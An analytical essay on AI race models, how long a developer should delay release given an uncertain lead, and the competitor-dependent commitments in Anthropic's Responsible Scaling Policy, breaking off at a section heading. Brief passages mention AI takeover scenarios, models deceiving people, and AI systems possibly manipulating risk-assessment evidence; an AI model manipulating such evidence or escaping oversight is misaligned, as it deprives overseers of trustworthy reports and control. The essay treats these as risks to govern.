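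Sharing the gains from AI has the opposite effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be greater than 1. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, these payoffs give an enmity of W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good (C = 4), enmity is 0.2, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose full safety.

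Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most attractive when the countries are nearly level, and that some uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive. They also find cases in which the leader pauses and the follower keeps racing, so a leader can't assume that its rival will pause too.

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams know nothing about their capabilities, the basic model gives a safety level of µ/(en) with n teams, so going from two teams to four halves it. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because having more teams then makes it less likely that a weak and careless one wins.

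Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) to leave them worse off. In the same model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed. Firms could therefore cut corners on safety even if each knew exactly where it stood in the race.

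### When safety costs less speed

Much of the danger in these models comes from assuming that precautions slow a team down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states explicitly that if safety work slows the growth of AI capabilities, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side cuts safety even though both would be better off being careful.

Suppose precautions slowed a team only half as much as in the basic model, perhaps because some of the same work makes the AI more reliable and useful. A follower trailing by 0.2 would then have to choose a safety level 0.4 below the leader's to overtake it. The leader could choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.25. If precautions did not slow teams at all, both would choose full safety, and knowing who was ahead would not make the race more dangerous.

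But a developer cannot always choose to be safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that researchers need time to study AI systems at each level of capability, and that racing leaves them less time to do so. If a developer falls behind on safety and is willing to slow down, the research it needs may not exist yet.

Making a technology safer can also encourage people to use it more recklessly. In an example with enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that neither state deploys its most powerful technology when the risk of disaster on each attempt is above about 20%, but both do when it is below about 17%. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further reductions eventually make the race safer again, and states accept larger risks when enmity is higher.

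### When the harm falls unevenly

The basic model assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. If it instead hurts only the team that causes it, and the other team then succeeds safely, conceding is worth 1 − es to the follower, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower gets 1 − e if the leader succeeds and 1 if the leader fails. The leader can now choose a safety level as high as (1 + D)/(1 + e), because the follower has less reason to take a risk when it could benefit from the leader's failure. With a lead (D) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.8, that level is 0.67, compared with 0.25 in the basic model.

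States still have an incentive to cut corners even if each is harmed only by its own disasters. Stafford and colleagues tested a version of their model with this assumption, and their main results held. Each state still wanted to win, even though its rival's recklessness could no longer hurt it.

Competitors may also differ in how much they worry about a disaster. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state facing a less worried rival lowers its own safety too. Knowing a rival's capability is therefore not enough to predict how safely it will act.

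*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on several of the models above, separates three reasons to race: impatience, the harm a developer imposes on others, and the contest with rivals. Only the contest depends directly on who is ahead, so better information about rivals would leave the other two reasons in place.

Researchers have also started to test race games with AI systems as players. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played companies that chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice always earned more at first but raised the chance that the company would lose everything at the end. The language models followed more extreme strategies than people, so simulations that use them in place of executives or officials could mislead.

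### When rivals can see each other slow down

The models so far mostly concern what competitors know about each other's capabilities. Competitors trying to slow down together also need to know whether the others are slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if either firm's capability gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

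If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, they can slow to the pace of safety research, and racing constantly at full speed is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose, for example, that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Holding back then becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.5, and constant racing stops being stable above 1.

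This cooperation needs no binding agreement. Each firm holds back because it expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing too. But if firms can hide their progress until they release a model, a cheater gets a head start. If safety advances at half of top speed and a rival takes six months to find out, the cheater gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile, and cooperation collapses. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting an embedded evaluator such as METR reveal their internal progress.

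This conclusion differs from Armstrong and colleagues' because the firms can use the information differently. In the basic model, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by changing how careful it is. Here, a firm that sees its rival holding back can hold back too. The benefit depends on a disaster hurting the firms themselves, because if it harmed only the public and left their profits intact, they would have no reason in this model to slow down.

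Even information about rivals' behavior can backfire when trust is low. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. In one example, each sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If one time unit is a year, the firms discount the future at 10% a year, and a disaster would arrive after an average of one year of racing.

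If it takes more than about 28 months on average to detect that a rival has stopped, two willing firms can still agree to stop at the same time, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, each firm prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than about 7 months, a firm can risk stopping first because a willing rival will soon notice and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, while a large one would help.

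*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep the pact without outside enforcement. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. They would therefore need to know roughly how far apart they are to judge whether it could work.

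## How to weigh delay against speed when the lead is uncertain

Models of technology races describe how competitors respond to one another. A developer with a powerful AI system and an uncertain lead has the narrower problem of deciding how many months of safety work to do before going ahead.

### A simple calculation

The numbers in this calculation are illustrative and don't estimate the danger from any real company. Suppose a developer can release a model now or after t months of safety work, and whichever developer goes first determines the risk of a catastrophe. The total risk is:

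total risk = (1 − F(t)) × r(t) + F(t) × q

F(t) is the chance that a rival overtakes the developer within t months, r(t) is the risk from the developer's own model after t months of work, and q is the risk if the rival goes first.

Suppose the developer's own risk starts at 10% and halves every six months, the risk if the rival goes first, q, is 15%, and the lead is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months. After a three-month delay, the developer's own risk is 7.1% and there is a 25% chance that the rival has gone first. The total risk is 0.75 × 7.1% + 0.25 × 15%, or about 9%.

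| Delay in months | Chance the rival goes first | Own risk | Total risk if q is 15% | Total risk if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 8% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 42% | 5.6% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 50% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| 9 | 75% | 3.5% | 12.1% | 8.4% |
| 12 | 100% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

If q is 15%, the best delay is just under three months, and a six-month delay is no better than releasing at once. If q is 10%, the best delay is about five months, with a total risk of 7.4%.

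At the start, a month of safety work removes more than 1 percentage point of the developer's own risk. The delay also adds about 0.4 points, because it brings a one-in-twelve chance that the rival replaces a 10% risk with a 15% one. After three months, another month of work removes only 0.8 points, and the expected reduction is about 0.6 because there is a 25% chance that the rival has already made the work useless. The delay now adds about 0.7 points, because the rival would be replacing a 7% risk with a 15% one.

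The best delay depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is. If q is above about 24%, the developer should not delay at all. The chance that the rival is already ahead matters less than one might expect. If the rival will go first whatever the developer does, the total risk is higher, but the developer can't change the added risk, so the best delay stays the same.

### What knowing the lead would be worth

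A developer that knew its exact lead could keep working until just before the rival was ready. Its own risk would fall from the original 10% to 7.9% with a two-month lead and to 3.1% with a ten-month lead. Averaged over all leads from 0 to 12 months, the risk would be about 5.4%. Choosing the best delay without knowing the lead removes only about 1 point of risk, and knowing the lead removes another 3.6. If q is 10%, knowing the lead removes about 2 points.

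A rough estimate of the lead would also help. If an evaluator could say only whether the lead was longer than six months, the developer would wait six months after a yes and less than one month after a no. The average risk would be about 7.4%, so the yes-or-no answer would provide a little under half the benefit of knowing the exact lead.

A reliable minimum for the lead is also useful. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If a lead were equally likely to be anything from 4 to 14 months, the best delay in the illustration would be exactly four months, with a risk of 6.3%. But an American company can't rely on that minimum, because its nearest rival is probably another American company.

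A developer that could watch its rival closely would not need to know its lead in advance. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader pacing itself stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. With perfect information about the rival, the same approach would reduce the risk in the illustration to 5.4%. With information two months old, the developer would have to stop waiting about two months early to be sure of going first.

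### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes the rival's speed is fixed, but a rival may react to a delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies moving from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts. In its illustrative scenario, they take 18 months when racing, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Applying the same rule to all three on how much computing power goes to research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of that benefit.

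A delay may also slow a rival that copies the leader's models and methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. If halting doubled every possible lead in the illustration, the best delay would rise from just under three months to about six, and the total risk would fall to 7.5%.

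An agreement between the two developers could reduce risk more than any delay one developer chose alone. If both waited until their own risk fell to 5%, the total risk would be 5% whoever went first. Without an agreement, the total would average 5.4% even if the developer knew its exact lead.

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people alive now count. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument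 for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count, since someone who also counted future generations would accept much less risk of extinction. In the illustration, if each month of delay did as much harm as 0.3 points of added risk, the best delay would fall to about six weeks.

The least certain number may be how quickly safety work reduces risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes, as the illustration does, that safety research has diminishing returns, but that assumption doesn't determine how fast risk falls. If the developer's risk took a year to halve instead of six months, the best delay would be about 1.3 months and would remove only 0.1 points of risk. If it took more than about 17 months to halve, any delay would make things worse.

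*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that wants to limit the monthly risk without losing the lead. Gan's scenario allows 30 months to develop AI that surpasses top experts, 18 months at full speed plus a 12-month lead. To meet the limit, safety research would have to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous. At the rate Gan assumes, this would take at least 17 months even if the developer used all its computing power for safety. The developer therefore cannot both meet the limit and keep the lead if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

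Gan also finds that a delay can set a developer back by less time than it seems to. A developer could do only safety research at first, while its computing power kept growing, and then follow its original development plan. If its computing power quadrupled in a year, a developer that started a year late would need only one-eighth of its computers for the original plan, instead of half, and could use the rest for more safety research or for customers.

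However, waiting also carries risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using the current one. A pause stops only the first. A developer that delays a public release while thousands of copies of the model work on its own research may therefore reduce the risk less than the illustration suggests.

### The case for speed

Anthropic argues in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe. If others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In the formula, this is the case where q is larger than r.

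That argument supports less speed than it may seem to. With q at 15%, the developer in the illustration should still wait almost three months, even though it is safer than its rival. It would be justified in going ahead at once only if it believed its rival was about two and a half times as dangerous as itself.

Amodei adds that a leading company can get others to improve their safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he accepts that a company that isn't first can also have this influence, though less of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing for the lead makes other companies race too. Mowshowitz also considers Anthropic's own safety standard "woefully inadequate". If that is right,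 getting others to match it would not be enough.

When the competitors are countries, the argument also concerns how the winner would use AI. Anthropic, in its scenarios for the US and China in 2028, says democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. Someone who fears what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI can therefore set q very high, even if that government's engineers are as careful as American ones.

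Defenders may also need strong models. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against systems that others build carelessly or misuse. This is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a developer can do that without a general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like researching human psychology with "experiments on bacteria". He now thinks models are advanced enough to teach researchers a great deal, so the same argument favors slowing down. It would favor speed again only if today's models were too different from the dangerous ones for safety work to carry over.

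### The case for caution

A developer can also use its lead to work on safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a plan in which the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on alignment. In another, the US government secures one to three years, and the most ambitious plan relies on international cooperation to provide ten years. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

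AI Futures Project illustrates how a year's lead might reduce risk. In its example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and careful pacing reduces this to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. These figures are judgments, not measurements, but they show why someone who thinks the danger is high would consider it a waste not to use a lead to slow down.

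The timing of a delay matters too. The AI Futures Project argues that time is most valuable late in development, when the danger is greatest and more capable models can help with safety research. A developer that used its whole lead on today's models would have none left for that stage. But a developer that saves its lead can't be sure it will still have one by then.

A delay may also help people outside the company. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman says companies may have to slow down to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. Banks and hospitals, for example, could fix flaws in their software before a new model made them easy to exploit. This would help only if they used the time and attackers didn't get an equally capable model from someone else.

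Competitors may also overestimate the danger from one another. Suppose two developers each have a true risk of 10%, but each believes the other's is 25%. Both will go ahead immediately, for a total risk of 10%. If each knew the other's risk was also 10%, it would wait about five months even without an agreement. American governments overestimated both the German atomic bomb program and the Soviet missile force, and companies also have commercial reasons to think badly of their rivals.

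*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related objection to letting Amodei judge the right pace. Karpf believes the concern about safety is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and would benefit from all of Amodei's proposals. This is a reason for someone other than the leading company to estimate r and q, since a small bias in either could turn a decision to wait into a decision to release, but it doesn't show that the proposals are wrong.

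Staying ahead can also shorten the time available to everyone. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says that Anthropic has at times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A leader shows rivals what is possible, gives investors a reason to fund those rivals, and may provide models for them to copy. If a developer pushes ahead to gain three months for safety work and its rivals respond by speeding up by three months, it has gained no extra time for that work.

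### Judging by absolute risk or by marginal risk

A developer that judges by absolute risk waits until its model meets a fixed limit, while one that judges by marginal risk compares its model with those of its rivals.

In the illustration, suppose the developer sets an absolute risk limit of 5%. It will wait six months, and if its rival has no such limit, the total risk will be 10%. If the developer instead judges by marginal risk, it will release at once, because its own 10% risk is lower than its rival's 15%, and the total will again be 10%. Both approaches do worse than the best delay of just under three months, because the first leaves out the rival and the second leaves out the chance that there is time to wait.

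The two approaches give very different results when everyone uses them. If both developers keep to the 5% limit, the total risk is at most 5%. If both judge by marginal risk and each thinks the other is more dangerous, both release at once. Small risks can also add up. If ten developers each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, each can call its contribution small, but the total risk is about 18%.

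Both approaches can also distort a company's judgment. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company that must pause at a dangerous level of capability has a reason not to declare that its model has reached that level. If the policy makes an exception when rivals are equally dangerous, the company has a reason to argue that its marginal risk is small even when it isn't. An outside evaluator can check whether a model has reached the dangerous level with access to one company, but needs evidence about several companies to check a claim about marginal risk.

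AI Futures Project suggests an absolute limit on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, but would base it on what the US could achieve without losing its lead. If China sped up, the US could relax the limit. Even at 1% per month, three companies would together reach about a 42% risk in 18 months, whereas US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A limit that depends on a rival's progress can therefore permit far more risk than aviation regulators would accept.

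### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers that care only about the common good can release dangerous models too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the most optimistic member. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm.

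If each of N members has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16% chance of mistakenly acting, so the chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four members and 82% with ten.

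The remedy is to demand better evidence before acting alone. Each member should ask what the action would be worth if every other member had estimated its value to be lower. In an example where actions are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues find that each of four members should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. The members can also pool their evidence, hold a majority vote or follow an existing law.

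The unilateralist's curse applies to releasing a dangerous model when several developers could do it and one release is enough to cause the harm. It is weaker if they all rely on the same tests, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes, and it disappears if only one developer has the ability. A developer that is unsure of its lead therefore doesn't know how much extra caution it needs. If three rivals have held back an equivalent model for months, their restraint is evidence against releasing it, but if they have no such model, the lack of a release isn't evidence either way.

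The unilateralist's curse also applies to agreements to wait because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it arises when any one member can spoil a joint effort. If a pause needs all five leading developers, and each has an independent 16% chance of wrongly deciding that the pause is a mistake, there is a 58% chance that at least one will break it. One developer's decision to delay by itself is different because it doesn't stop the others from going ahead.

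*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without wide consent usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge awkward cases such as Galileo, who defied the Church, and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. They suggest that in the past the curse may have offset people's excessive deference to authority. Frontier AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to release their models, so they are less likely to be too deferential.

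### Which mistake costs more

A developer can wrongly believe that it leads and wait too long, or wrongly believe that it trails and release too soon. Suppose q, the risk if the rival releases first, is 15%. If the developer has no lead but thinks it has six months, it waits and the rival releases first, so the risk is 15% instead of the 10% from releasing at once. If it has a six-month lead but thinks it has none, it releases at once with a risk of 10%, when waiting would have lowered the risk to 5%. Each mistake adds 5 percentage points of risk. If q is 10%, the first mistake adds no risk and the second still adds 5 points. The first mistake adds more risk when the rival is more dangerous.

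For small errors, overestimating the lead is much worse than underestimating it. If the true lead is six months and the developer plans on seven, the rival goes first and the risk is 15% instead of 5%. If the developer plans on five, the risk is 5.6%. A developer that intends to use most of its lead should therefore stop well short of its best estimate, unless it can tell when the rival is about to go first.

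When several developers make the same mistake about their position, wrongly believing they are behind is worse than wrongly believing they are ahead. Suppose two equally careful developers have equally capable systems. If both believe they are six months ahead, both wait and the risk falls to 5%. If both believe they are behind, both release immediately and the risk stays at 10%. Wrongly believing they are behind is also harder to correct, because a developer that has published its model's weights can't take them back, while one that is still waiting can change its plans when it learns that a rival is close.

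## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer can decide whether to delay when the time comes, or promise in advance how it will behave. Some promises apply whatever other companies do, while others apply only if the developer is ahead, or only if its rivals are careful too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risk, contains the most detailed conditional promises.

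### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under that promise, Anthropic had to wait if it lacked the safeguards, even if a rival overtook it.

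Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy partly because its capability thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected and American politics had moved toward competitiveness and growth. It also said one company might be unable to implement the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that stopping top-priority operations by the world's best state hackers was "currently not possible".

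Biological risk is an example of the ambiguity Anthropic described. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

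The timing of the rewrite gave critics a reason for suspicion. On February 10, Anthropic had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. A company learns most about what a promise will require just before it has to act on it, but that is also when outsiders most need the company to keep it.

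In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the old policy, for example, can't get those years back. Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued.

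Karnofsky's point is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic hid its freedom to change course. But it also means the old promise was always weaker than its summary suggested, so people who relied on the summary misjudged the promise.

An older dispute is about whether Anthropic promised to stay slightly behind the most capable models. In 2023 the company said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Some supporters and researchers came away from conversations with its leaders believing it had made such a promise. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported that it beat GPT-4 on many tests, some of them felt misled, while others replied that the company had made no such commitment. Outsiders can't settle this because there was no agreed public text. The promise would also have been hard to keep precisely, since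 Anthropic could not see its rivals' unreleased models.

### What Appendix A requires

The written commitments about competitors are in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2 but still lists version 3.4 as current, so the commitments have not changed.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic then has to do |
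|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
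| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even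 more acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power normally triples in a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Together, these equal a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, one year's increase would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

The acceleration test measures a change in the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Suppose a rival has improved quickly but steadily for years, while Anthropic is behind it and has only just doubled its own pace. Anthropic might then have a "highly capable" model when the rival, with the better model, does not. Being "in the lead" in Appendix A therefore means being first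 to automate research or to get a dramatic acceleration from it, not having the most capable system.

To end a delay, Anthropic would have to show that its models would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if teams backed by leading states tried to misuse or steal them. It would also have to guard against its own employees, including the chief executive, and show that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. By then AI might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so the policy also calls for considering whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

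But Anthropic can also stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Suppose it is six months ahead, needs nine months to prepare the safety argument, and considers a lead significant only if it is at least two months. If its rivals keep going while it waits, it will delay for about four months and may then continue without the argument. The commitment can make Anthropic use most of its lead for safety work, but it never requires the company to let a rival overtake it.

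### When the evidence is unclear

Anthropic's duty to delay when it leads applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, so it doesn't apply when the evidence is mixed or missing. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

Clear evidence about every competitor is hard to get. Suppose Anthropic has three serious rivals whose progress is independent, and "clear evidence" means 90% confidence that none of them will soon develop such a model. If the rivals are equally likely to develop one, each can have at most about a 3.5% chance. If each had a 20% chance, Anthropic could be only 51% confident. Tests of released models can't provide the missing confidence because they don't cover unreleased ones.

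Appendix A does not define "soon", "imminently" or "significant", so people who agree on the facts can still reach different answers. For example, with the nearest rival four months behind, Anthropic would be in the lead if "soon" meant within three months, but not if it meant within six.

The commitment to match careful competitors is also easy to avoid triggering, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of being able to provide that evidence, there is only a 33% chance that all five can. One careless or secretive company removes the duty. Appendix A therefore requires no delay when rivals are close and at least one of them is careless, a situation that is especially dangerous in race models.

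Under Appendix A, uncertainty counts against delay, whereas an earlier version of the policy made it a reason for caution. From October 2024, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards unless it could make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a dangerous threshold.

One reason to treat the two cases differently is that Anthropic can investigate its own models but can't make a rival reveal anything. If Anthropic had to delay whenever it might be in the lead, a rival could hold it back indefinitely by staying secretive. But that doesn't justify ignoring a probable lead. In the previous section's illustration, a developer whose lead could be anything from 0 to 12 months did best by waiting almost three months. Appendix A would require no delay in that case, because the developer has no clear evidence of a lead.

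Anthropic can end a delay on weaker evidence than it needs to start one. The duty to delay begins only when the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends once the company "no longer" believes its lead is significant. The appendix also doesn't require Anthropic to investigate whether it leads. The company promises "best efforts" only to assess how well careful competitors reduce risk.

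Anthropic says its commitments may help prevent a race to the bottom if other developers prioritize safety and demonstrate it in ways that others can check. If a group of competitors all published strong evidence of their safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them or wait, even if nobody knew which company was ahead.

### Comparing rivals in a risk report

Anthropic has a separate duty to analyze its competitors in its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The duty applies if the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to that risk. It must then describe how its current and future capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits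 of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it. The trust is a group of outside trustees who elect some of the company's directors.

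This brings more people into the decision, but their power has limits. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October share-sale filing that the founders, acting with the employees, can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Whether the extra approval is required also depends on how the policy is interpreted. Anthropic must analyze competitors if it relies "partly" on marginal risk, but it needs the extra approval only if marginal risk plays a major role. The responsible scaling officer is responsible for judgment calls about what the policy means.

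Outside checks are limited too. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic does not have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore rewrite Appendix A without advance notice just before a duty to delay applied, though it would have to publish the change.

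### The test in November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. Zinner reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model, while the statement to investors is about the direction of the company's research.

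Anthropic's position had changed within weeks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

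The announcement doesn't establish that Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, because it was about the company's pace and future models, while Appendix A concerns a model that crosses the threshold. If no current model qualifies, Anthropic must ask whether it will "imminently" develop one that does. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't name the future models or give a date, but it dropped an earlier sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

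Evidence about competitors is a bigger obstacle. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that still holds, Anthropic could have clear evidence of a lead only if "soon" meant within a few weeks or months. Constantin also reports that on November 29 Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, so at least one rival may be approaching the same threshold.

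However, METR's estimate of the acceleration was lower for all developers together than for Anthropic alone, which could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals. The result has other possible explanations, and it is far from clear evidence that no competitor is near.

Anthropic does not appear to have said whether it considers itself "in the lead" under Appendix A. In its filing, it says it is "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that further reports will follow. Outsiders can't tell whether it has decided rivals are too close, believes it doesn't yet have a qualifying model, or hasn't made up its mind. If it decided the duty to delay didn't apply, Appendix A wouldn't require it to publish that decision or the evidence for it.

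Some consequences of the threshold don't depend on rivals. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or AI systems. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits information important for judging the risk. The last report came out on August 14, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

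### Delays that no clause required

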